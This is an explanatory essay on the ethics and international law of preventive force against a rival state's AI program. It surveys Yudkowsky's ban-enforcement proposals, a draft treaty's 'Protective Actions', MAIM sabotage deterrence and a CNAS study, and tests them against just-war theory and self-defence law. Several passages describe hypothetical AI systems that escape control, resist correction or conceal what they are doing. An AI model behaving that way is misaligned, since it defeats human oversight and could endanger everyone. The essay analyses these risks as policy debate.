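# The Ethics of Preventive Force Against Another State's Dangerous AI Program

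## What would it mean to use preventive force against an AI program?

Preventive force is force that a state uses to stop a threat before it becomes imminent. The best-known cases are air strikes on nuclear reactors. Since 2023, some researchers and strategists have argued that a state or group of states should be ready to sabotage or even bomb another country's AI program before it produces a catastrophically dangerous system. Their proposals differ in who would act and after what warning, but all of them raise the question of whether a state may morally or legally attack another that has attacked nobody. This question is especially hard for AI because the rules on force were developed for armies and weapons, and an AI program is mostly a private business.

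### The parts of an AI program

A frontier AI program is a company's or government's effort to build the most capable general AI systems. Training one of these systems takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The chips sit in data centers, large buildings full of servers and cooling equipment. The biggest data centers use as much electricity as a city, so a program also depends on power plants and grid connections. The hardware's bulk makes it easy to see and hard to move. It is also slow to replace, because very few companies can make the chips and a large data center can take years to plan and build.

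The rest of a program is much less tangible. During training, the chips adjust a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Finished weights are a computer file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, which takes far less hardware than training it. The program's researchers and engineers know what Barnett and Scher call algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training cheaper or the resulting models better. A strike on a data center destroys neither the weights nor this knowledge if copies of the weights exist elsewhere and the staff survive. "Force against an AI program" can thus mean disabling machines, damaging files or killing people, and these acts differ enormously in moral seriousness.

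Most AI development is civilian and privately owned. Companies sell AI to the public as an all-purpose product, and investors, rather than defence ministries, have paid for most of it. Barnett and Scher describe the present as close to a "light-touch" world, in which private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop AI with limited government intervention. They doubt that this can last, since governments will want more say as AI gains military and economic weight. For now, data center staff are civilians, and the machines that train new models may also serve hospitals, banks and schools. The government may know little about what the company is building, let alone direct it. A nuclear weapons program is normally a government project from the start, which makes it much easier to attribute to the state.

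### Two dangers

The nonprofit METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people take to do the same work. In its original chart, that length doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do better at coding, where a computer can check the answers, than at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The pace has alarmed some insiders and governments. Coxon, a departing Anthropic expert, said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the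 end of the decade, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of "a dangerous tipping point" in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Two different fears lie behind the case for force: loss of control and strategic monopoly. (Barnett and Scher also worry about misuse by terrorists, but that danger comes mainly from the spread of models, and a strike on one program would do little about it.)

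Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop it. People fear this because engineers adjust a model's weights until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its aims into it directly, and have no dependable way to check what it will do in situations that the training did not cover. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal 2026) reports that the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that studies frontier models, told Burnham in a letter of 29 November 2026 that nobody has yet found a way to make a model reliably do what its developers want. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but it could be fatal in a system far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, because such a system might successfully resist correction. Barnett and Scher regard the loss of human power, probably followed by extinction,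 as the default result of building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) in the near term. Many researchers put the odds much lower.

Automation adds to the worry. AI companies already use AI agents to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains how this could become a loop in which more capable AI does more of the research, and the research yields more capable AI. Under what is known as recursive self-improvement, each generation would shape the next with little or no human involvement. The Institute treats the speed of this process as uncertain and allows that progress could slow down. Nobody in this scenario wants the outcome, and that matters for the ethics of preventive force. The company has made a mistake, perhaps a reckless one, and its government may not have understood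 the risk. The country's own citizens suffer along with everyone else.

Strategic monopoly is the outcome in which one state controls AI so powerful that no other state can resist it. The system works as its makers intended, and the harm comes from how a government chooses to use it. The government could disarm its rivals, dictate terms to them or, in the version Barnett and Scher fear, lock the world into a stable authoritarian regime. It may also choose to do none of this, but that possibility will not reassure its rivals much. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). A state whose power is about to grow cannot credibly promise not to exploit that power later. A declining rival may then prefer to fight now, even if it expects no attack, because any settlement it can get later will be worse.

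A single AI program can pose two dangers at once, roughly like those of a neighbour running a reactor that may melt down and a neighbour building a bomb. Barnett and Scher, for example, assign a high risk of both loss of control and harmful lock-in to a scenario in which the US government races for unilateral control over AI. A state that wanted to attack such a program would be tempted to cite whichever danger suited the audience. Which danger it is relying on matters a great deal, because nearly every argument about force leads to a different conclusion for each.

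The law of self-defence is built around one state's attack on another. A state that fears a strategic monopoly fears what another government will do to it, however far off that may be, but loss of control involves no hostile government, so the law does not obviously cover it. Just-war theorists ask whether the target is liable, meaning that it has lost its right not to be attacked because it is responsible for an unjust threat. A government that seeks to dominate others is plausibly liable, much more so than one that has misjudged a technical risk, although the gap would narrow if the second government had ignored repeated warnings.

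The alternatives to force also depend on whether the danger is loss of control or a government's pursuit of monopoly. Loss of control threatens the developing state's own people, so that state has strong reason to stop once it is convinced of the danger, and evidence or joint inspections might end the program without bombing. A government seeking a monopoly already understands what its rivals fear, so better evidence will not persuade it to stop, though guarantees or a share in the control of the technology might.

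Advocates of force tend to overlook the attacker's own position. If the attacking state runs a frontier program, wrecking a rival's program leaves the danger of losing control of AI roughly unchanged, unless the attacker's program is safer or also stops. If the fear is that one state will gain a monopoly, a successful attack may give the attacker that monopoly.

### Preventive and pre-emptive force

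Pre-emptive force is force against an attack that a state believes is imminent, meaning so close that waiting would forfeit the chance to defend. The usual example is the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel struck first at Egypt while Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai, although scholars still argue over how close an Egyptian attack was. Preventive force is used earlier, before an attack is imminent. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to keep Saddam Hussein from using weapons of mass destruction, or passing them to militants, at some later date, though nobody had shown that an Iraqi attack was on its way. The Bush administration still spoke of pre-emption, a word that carries less stigma and that officials often use for preventive force.

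The US Department of Defense defines a preventive war as one that a state starts because it believes that conflict is inevitable, though not imminent, and that delay would bring greater risk. A state worried about loss of control need not believe that conflict is inevitable, since it can fear a rival's AI program without expecting any war with that rival. The belief that delay would bring greater risk still applies, and it is the main argument for attacking AI programs.

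An attack on an AI program would nearly always be preventive. It would be pre-emptive if the target government had a finished system and was about to use it against a neighbour. The proposals for force concern a much earlier point, when the dangerous system does not yet exist and the program consists of people, buildings and plans.

### The rules on resorting to force

Two bodies of rules apply to the decision to use force, and both are called *jus ad bellum*. (*Jus in bello* covers how the parties may fight once they have begun.) The legal rules are based on the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) forbids members the "threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence, so even an announced policy of striking AI programs needs a legal defence. The Charter allows two exceptions. The first is Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right"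 of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Lawyers dispute whether this right also covers an attack that has not yet begun, and they argue largely over a nineteenth-century standard named after the steamboat *Caroline*. The second is Article 42, which lets the Security Council authorise force when measures such as sanctions would be inadequate. The Council can do this before any armed attack if it finds a "threat to the peace" under Article 39. But it needs nine votes out of fifteen, with none of the five permanent members opposed, and the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members.

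The moral rules come from just-war theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *War* places between pacifism, which rejects all war, and the "realist" view that morality has no application to it. The tradition sets six conditions for resorting to war:

- Just cause: the war is an attempt to avert the right kind of injury, such as an act of aggression.
- Legitimate authority: the body that wages the war has the standing to do so.
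- Right intention: that body really pursues the just cause and is not using it as a pretext.
- Last resort, or necessity: no less harmful means would avert the threat.
- Prospect of success: the war is likely enough to achieve its aim.
- Proportionality: the good that the war secures outweighs the harm it does.

Philosophers disagree about how strictly to apply the list. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires a state to meet all six conditions. The current entry treats only last resort and proportionality as indispensable, on the grounds that a war that fails the other conditions might still be the least awful option. A state that attacks a rival's AI program partly for commercial advantage therefore acts wrongly on the stricter view whatever the stakes, while on the looser view its motives count against it but the prospect of extinction could outweigh them.

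Proportionality and last resort are easily confused. Proportionality requires comparing the attack with doing nothing, while last resort requires comparing it with every other option that might remove or reduce the threat. If doing nothing meant certain extinction, almost any attack would be proportionate, but it would still be wrong if a negotiated halt would have worked as well. Nobody can know these results in advance, so both comparisons have to use expected harms, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. AI experts disagree very widely about those probabilities.

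Prospect of success is also hard to judge. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that war has no universal measure of success and gives the example of Libya in 2011, where NATO's military victory was never in doubt but the country collapsed afterwards. An attacker could define success as wrecking a data center, delaying a program by a year or making a government abandon the work. Only the last comes close to removing the danger, and it depends on a decision that the attacker does not control.

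The six conditions also presuppose a war, but most proposals for AI involve something smaller, a single raid or act of sabotage. Some theorists judge such acts by a separate set of principles for limited force, called *jus ad vim*. Renic takes the guiding idea of *jus ad vim* from the political scientist Daniel Brunstetter. It is a presumption against escalation, under which a limited strike may replace a larger conflict but may not be a step towards one. The state that is attacked partly determines whether a strike stays limited, and the two countries with the most advanced AI programs both have nuclear weapons.

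## Who has proposed such force, and on what terms?

Four proposals dominate the discussion. In a 2023 essay, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, which states would back with force. His institute turned the idea into a draft treaty in 2025. The same year, three other Americans argued that rival powers would hold one another back by threatening sabotage. In August 2026, a researcher at a Washington think tank urged the US government to prepare in case China gets ahead.

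### A ban with force behind it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of new technology, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too short. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and that researchers who failed the first time would not survive to try again. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, track all sales of them and limit the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower that limit over the years as better methods let developers train powerful systems with less computing power.

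If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, the members should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted governments to put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He was worried about losing control of AI. He told governments not to frame anything as a conflict of national interests, and he wanted China to see that the United States was giving up the technology too and not seeking an advantage.

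The essay caused an uproar, and a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing. Some readers thought that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons against countries that refused to sign. He replied on Twitter that he supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He wanted governments to accept the risk that the other side might retaliate with nuclear weapons for a conventional strike.

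He argued that if Britain, the United States and China came to believe that a very large training run might kill everyone, they would not let Russia go ahead with one, even if they knew that Russia would answer an attack with nuclear weapons. In his view, both world wars began partly because it was unclear what would make states fight, so the three countries should tell Russia their position well in advance. He thought the warning would be just as important if they were wrong about AI, since Russia would still need to know how they would act.

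Most international agreements, including those on nuclear weapons, bind only the states that sign them, and Yudkowsky conceded to his critics that an alliance would be doing something extraordinary if it declared that it would strike a non-member. He offered Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He considered a plan that needed every country's consent impossible, so he saw threatening non-members as the only option left, though he did not expect any government to adopt it.

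Yudkowsky returned to the subject after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he defends the force of law and rejects violence by individuals. He argues that lawful force, at its best, is predictable and avoidable, as when people know they can stay out of prison by paying their taxes. He wants force to be equally predictable and avoidable in the case of AI. States would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centers under international supervision, and anyone who didn't try to build superintelligence would have nothing to fear.

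Yudkowsky opposes private violence mainly because he thinks it would not work. If an attacker ruined one company, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed, and if one researcher died before making a discovery, someone else would soon make a different one. He argues that stopping 5% of AI research would delay human extinction slightly and save nobody, and that only a rule that applies everywhere could help. The same reasoning counts against a state bombing one rival's program while other programs continue. The 2026 essay describes the airstrike he proposed in 2023 as a way to protect a ban that was already working. He has not proposed bombing data centers now, when there is no ban to enforce.

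In a new example, the new essay imagines that North Korea, which Yudkowsky credits with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a data center that nobody can monitor. He says diplomats should tell its government that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He sees no reason to use a nuclear weapon when an ordinary missile would be enough. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since it would not survive the consequences, but he would still support the strike despite that risk.

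### The ban as a treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published its draft treaty online to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president. Article XII, "Protective Actions", contains the rules on force. Member states would declare that developing superintelligence anywhere threatens them all. They would invoke the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and add that the scale and speed of the threat may call for "pre-emptive actions".

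A party could act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying, or "imminently intends" to try, to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the treaty's main prohibitions. Here "imminently" refers to the start of the forbidden work, not to an attack, so most Protective Actions would be preventive even though the drafters call them pre-emptive. The target need not have joined the treaty.

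Any party could decide on its own to use force. *Article XII* requires force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and it lists milder steps that should normally come first: trade restrictions or sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A party could skip these steps in an emergency or when time was short. It would not need the Council's approval or have to wait for its answer, because the appeal is only one of several steps it might try.

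The permitted means include cyber operations, seizure of chip clusters, and military attacks on AI hardware. The drafters do not mention attacks on researchers. Parties would have to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves much to the attacker's judgment.

Other limits are firmer. A party could not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or extracting resources, and could not occupy land permanently. When it attacked, or as soon as security allowed, it would have to publish a statement explaining its purpose, identifying the activities and assets it was targeting, and promising to stop once the target met stated conditions. The action would end when the treaty's monitoring agency certified that the work had ceased, when the target had verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips,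 or when the attacker decided that the threat had passed.

The treaty's Executive Council would review every Protective Action afterwards and could trigger measures against a party whose attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. In return, the parties would promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or an act of aggression, and not to retaliate. A party that broke the ban would have agreed beforehand to accept an attack on its data centers. A country outside the treaty would have made no such promise, and lawyers would dispute whether the members could authorize force against it.

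*Article XII* therefore sets stricter terms for an attacker than the TIME essay did, with duties to explain the attack, to stop and to submit to review. It also allows more states to attack. Yudkowsky's examples involve great powers that act together and warn their target publicly, whereas under the treaty a single member could act on its own evidence and explain itself later.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

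Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They expect states to keep competing, and their plan for avoiding disaster does not rely on a worldwide ban. Two parts of the plan are to strengthen national economies and armies through AI and to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists. The third part, which involves force, is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a form of deterrence in which each state expects its rivals to disable any of its AI projects that threaten them.

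Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a state that races to build superintelligence in the hope of dominating the others. It may lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or it may keep control and be able to overpower its rivals. The rivals have reason to fear for their survival in both cases, so they need not work out which is more likely. They can respond with sabotage, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A government that understands this will expect sabotage if it tries to dominate the others, and it may decide that trying is not worthwhile. The three believe that the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not those powers have announced it.

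The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. But while nuclear retaliation punishes an attack, a MAIM attack is meant to stop a rival before it finishes its AI system. That makes it preventive force, although the threat of it may also deter.

It is not always clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, treats it largely as a prediction that great powers will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence. Versions of the paper's summary also differ on whether states may threaten sabotage or carry it out. One says that states that want to survive "may threaten to sabotage" dangerous projects, while another, *On the Rationality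 of Deterring ASI*, says they "may preventively sabotage" them.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written for a general audience in TIME, argues that the United States "must make clear" that it will retaliate against any rival's destabilizing AI project, especially one that aims at superintelligence, and should expand its capacity for cyberattacks. This is a recommendation, so a government that adopted it would need a moral defence, which a forecast of what states will do would not require.

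Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the possible attacks as a ladder of escalation. Espionage is at the bottom, since a state must first learn what its rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers make a project fail in ways that look like an accident or a technical fault. The authors compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If secrecy proves too limiting, a state may openly launch cyberattacks on a data center or its power supply. The next step is physical, or "kinetic", attacks on data centers, which some leaders might consider but the authors call "likely unnecessary". At the top, in dire circumstances, a state may threaten things unrelated to AI or enter into wider hostilities.

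Because sabotage could set off a war, they propose several safeguards. Governments should explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger conflict. They should also improve their cyberattacks, because a state that can disable a project that way has less reason to bomb it. Developers should put large data centers in remote places, much as Cold War planners kept missile sites away from cities. Governments should keep advanced chips from rogue regimes and extremists, whom the threat of sabotage may not deter.

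Another safeguard is inspection, which would help states avoid sabotaging ordinary AI services. Spies may not be able to tell a data center that runs public chatbots from one that is training a superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually do some of the inspecting without revealing a company's secrets. The trigger for sabotage is still loosely defined, because each government would have to judge for itself whether a project is "destabilizing."

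Since MAIM is mutual, an American project is as exposed to attack as a Chinese one. In late 2024, a commission of the US Congress recommended a crash program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that China would not stand by while the United States built a technology that it would either use to dominate China or lose control of. Here they use the threat of force to argue for American restraint. The TIME version, which is about what the United States should threaten to do to others, gives this argument less weight.

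### Planning for a Chinese lead

The most recent proposal comes from Jacob Stokes, who was a national security staffer in the Obama administration and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. His CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, examines how AGI would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without forecasting when it will arrive, and considers four situations: both countries are pursuing it, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it.

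Stokes finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. He also argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rival, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. He names five ways AGI could affect the balance of power, including faster economic growth, new military capabilities and loss of control.

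The summary ends with nine recommendations. One is that the government should run a "scenario exercise" on when and how it might step in to keep China from building AGI. Officials would act out an imagined crisis to see what choices they would face, without committing anyone to an attack. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This suggests that CNAS is worried mainly about China's power rather than the technology itself, since a government that expected AGI to escape human control would be unlikely to want its own copy. Yudkowsky, by contrast, would ban AGI in both countries.

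In the body of the report, Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. He adds that conventional munitions would be enough to destroy a data center. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, though the term would apply equally to China if the United States were ahead. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, quotes Stokes as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

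Stokes went somewhat further at an online event on 3 September. He said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how earlier policymakers learned the science of nuclear weapons and then worked out what it meant for policy. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese-language site in Canada, takes these remarks from the South China Morning Post and adds that the report's options include preventive strikes before China has AGI.

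Headlines dropped most of the qualifications. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) fairly describes the part of the report on force but leaves out the diplomacy. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents Stokes as calling for the bombing itself, which neither his recommendations nor his remarks at the event support. 三立新聞網's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*, a Taiwanese news report, describes his aim as keeping the technology from getting out of control. That confuses the two dangers, because his proposed exercise is about stopping China.

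William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, was an early critic. He warned that strikes on Chinese data centers could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He said that attacking the centers over how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness".

The headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha), accuses a US think tank of extreme recklessness for proposing attacks on Chinese data centres. The article's writer objects that the proposal cites a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and so pushes technological competition towards armed conflict. The longer text on 华侨网 acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but its author thinks that openly discussing military strikes still damages relations.

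Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, attributed the proposal to American anxiety, according to 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026). The harshest reply came from Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of the state-run Global Times. He warned that if the United States attacked Chinese data centers, China would extend its retaliation beyond the Asia-Pacific region and fire missiles at the American mainland, 三立新聞網 reports. Neither man speaks for the Chinese government, but Stokes himself sees a greater danger of war between the two countries in bombing than in any other option.

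### The terms compared

The proposals in Yudkowsky's essays and the draft treaty would bar both the attacker and the target from building superintelligence. The other two proposals would let the attacker keep its own AI program.

| Proposal | Who may strike | Whom | Trigger | Means | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essays (2023 and 2026) | States that have agreed on a worldwide ban | Any country that defies the ban, including non-members and nuclear powers | A forbidden data center, once diplomacy has failed | Conventional airstrike or missile; no first use of nuclear weapons | Loss of control |
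| MAIM (2025) | Any rival state able to do so | Any state with a destabilizing project, including the United States | A bid for superintelligence or AI dominance | Espionage, covert sabotage and cyberattack; bombing "likely unnecessary"; wider hostilities in dire circumstances | Loss of control and strategic monopoly |
| *Article XII* (2025) | Any party to the treaty, alone if it chooses | Any state or other actor, whether or not it has joined | Credible evidence of work on superintelligence, or of an imminent intention to begin; last resort | Cyber operations, seizure of chips, military attack on hardware and facilities | Loss of control |
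| CNAS (2026) | The United States | China | China is close to AGI or gets it first | A scenario exercise for now; the options under study run from diplomacy to bombing | A shift of power to China |

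## Does the law of self-defence allow it?

*Article XII* and the defenders of MAIM both describe attacks on AI projects as self-defence. Under the UN Charter, that is the only lawful ground a state has for using force in another country without the Security Council's approval or the target's consent. Lawyers agree that a state may defend itself once an armed attack has begun, but they have long disagreed about how much earlier it may act. Discussions of that question usually start with the burning of an American steamboat in 1837.

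### The *Caroline*

That December, rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. Many of them were Americans, though the US government had tried, without much success, to keep its citizens out of the rebellion. A privately owned steamer, the *Caroline*, carried men and arms to the island from Fort Schlosser in New York. Kearley's *Raising the Caroline* recounts that the local British commander, Colonel McNab, meant to destroy the ship in Canadian territory. By nightfall on 29 December it had returned to Schlosser, and he attacked it there. The people on board, including 23 Americans who had been unable to find beds in the town, did not resist. McNab's men killed at least one American, set the ship on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls.

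The dispute resumed in 1840, when New York arrested a British subject for murder and arson over the raid. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote to the British minister in Washington that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence, "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Webster asked why they could not have warned the people on board, waited for daylight or seized the ship instead of burning it. Green notes in *Docking the Caroline* that the British envoy Lord Ashburton accepted this statement of the law in 1842 but insisted that the raid had satisfied it.

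The Nuremberg tribunal used Webster's words in 1946 when it rejected Germany's claim to have invaded Norway in self-defence, and many textbooks now treat them as the law. Green compared them with what governments have said and done since 1945 and found that governments rarely cite them. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has not cited them in its self-defence cases. Governments and the Court do accept, almost without exception, the looser rule that self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. To meet the necessity requirement, a state must show that it had no reasonable alternative, but it need not have tried every peaceful measure first.

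Kearley thinks that modern lawyers have stretched the test far beyond its purpose, and that Webster was writing only about force used on the soil of a country at peace that cannot or will not stop private people from using its territory for hostile acts. A strike on a data center would be closer to that situation than most modern wars are, because a private company does the dangerous work and its government may have done nothing hostile. So Webster's strict wording would probably apply to AI even if Kearley is right about its narrow scope. But an AI company, unlike the rebels on Navy Island, may not intend to attack anyone.

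### How early may a state act?

Lawyers who stress the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 think a state may defend itself only once an attack has started. Those who stress "inherent right" think the Charter preserved the customary right as it stood in 1945, which they believe included a right to forestall an attack. The International Court of Justice has avoided choosing between these readings. In both *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) and *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2005), it noted that neither side had relied on a right to meet an imminent attack, and it gave no opinion on whether one exists.

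Even the narrowest reading of the law lets a state use force before it is hit. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) sets out the rules as a group of academic and military lawyers from several countries understood them. Those rules would let a state respond once an attacker has begun conduct that will end in harm, for example by shooting down a missile in flight. Germany takes about the same position, and denies that a state may strike a prospective attacker who has not yet begun an attack.

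Other governments accept force against an attack that is about to begin. France, for example, would act first against a cyberattack only if the attack was imminent and certain and its potential impact was serious enough. It rejects preventive self-defence. Graham finds support in states' statements for a right to act against imminent attacks, but no agreement on what "imminent" means. At a minimum, the evidence has to point to a specific and identifiable attack.

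Under a more permissive reading, imminence depends on when the defender will lose its last chance to act, however far off the attack may be. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, has long defended this "last window of opportunity" approach. George Brandis, then Australia's attorney-general, adopted it in a 2017 lecture, saying that a state may act when an attacker is "clearly committed to launching an armed attack" and the victim would otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively.

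Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a related list of considerations in 2012. They include how immediate the threat is, how probable an attack is, whether it would be part of a continuing pattern, how much damage it would do, and whether the state could act later with less harm to bystanders. Bethlehem was writing about armed groups such as terrorists, which hide their plans and strike without mobilizing an army. The British government has endorsed the list for use against such groups, and the United States draws on it. Critics object that it presents the views of a few powerful states as the practice of all states. Graham reports that even states that accept anticipatory self-defence have not agreed on such factors.

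The Bush administration made the broadest claim. Its National Security Strategy of September 2002 argued that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction, and asserted a right to act even when it was uncertain where and when an enemy would attack. This was a doctrine of preventive force, though the administration called it pre-emption. Few governments accepted it. Brandis said in the same lecture that Australia, which had joined the invasion of Iraq, did not adhere to any such doctrine. Graham states flatly that force against a non-imminent threat is unlawful under both the Charter and customary law.

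The International Court came close to the same view in the 2005 case. Uganda's high command had justified operations in Congo by the need to protect Uganda's security interests, a need the judges described as essentially preventative. They held that Article 51 does not permit force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict terms, and said a worried state could go to the Security Council.

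A High-level Panel that advised the United Nations Secretary-General had said much the same in 2004. The Panel accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack. It also took seriously the argument that some threats, such as terrorists with a nuclear weapon, are too dangerous to leave until they become imminent. But it would not let states decide for themselves when to use force against such threats, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". A state with good evidence of such a threat should instead go to the Security Council, which can authorize preventive force. If the Council refuses, the Panel reasoned, there will "by definition" be time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and for reconsidering force later.

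An article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, criticized the Panel for ignoring the incentives that states respond to. A government that believes its survival is at stake will probably not wait for a UN vote. That is a fair prediction, but it doesn't make acting without one legal, just as torture remains illegal even though some governments would use it if they thought their survival depended on it. The Panel's assumption that a distant threat leaves time for containment is easier to challenge, because the last good chance to stop a threat may come next week even if the threat is months away. This makes the last-window reading attractive for AI.

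### A training run in three months

Suppose a government learns from good intelligence that a rival country will begin a large training run in three months. The rival's own scientists think the system might escape their control. Their superiors know this and have decided to go ahead. They have threatened nobody, and they want the system mainly for the economy.

No armed attack has occurred, and there might never be one in the legal sense, even if the scientists turn out to be right. According to Graham, an armed attack must be deliberate. If a state accidentally fires a missile that crashes abroad, that is not an armed attack even if it injures people, although the state may be responsible for the damage under other rules. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice similarly looked for signs that Iran had aimed at the United States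 in particular. An AI system that escapes against everyone's wishes resembles the accidental missile. Some lawyers deny that an armed attack requires intent or fault. If they are right, a state could perhaps treat serious harm by an escaped system as an armed attack once the harm began, though by then it might have no effective defence. Even on this view, a training run that has not started is not an armed attack.

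It is also unclear who the attacker would be. In general, a private company's acts are not the acts of its state unless the government directs or controls them. States that claim a right to strike terrorists abroad say that the terrorist group itself is the attacker, but the engineers in this case are not plotting against anyone, and the AI system does not exist yet.

The rival government may still be breaking the law. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Mines in Albanian waters had killed more than forty British sailors, and the Court found Albania responsible. But it also ruled against Britain for sending its navy back to sweep the channel without permission. A government that lets a company run a reckless experiment might likewise have to explain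 itself to its neighbours, stop the experiment or compensate them, but its failure would not entitle them to bomb the laboratory.

Under the imminence reading, the main obstacle is that nobody intends an attack. The training run is three months away, but it would still have to produce a dangerous system, the safeguards would have to fail, and the system would have to do serious harm in other countries. The scientists think this might happen, but France requires certainty. The word "imminently" in *Article XII* does not help, because it refers to the forbidden work and not to an attack.

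The government that wants to strike has a real case that this is its last window to act. People can copy a finished model, and a sufficiently capable one might conceal what it is doing, so a strike that would have worked before training might achieve nothing afterwards. By waiting, the government could lose its chance to defend the state, which the rule on imminence exists to prevent. Bethlehem's factors also include the scale of the harm, which here could reach everybody.

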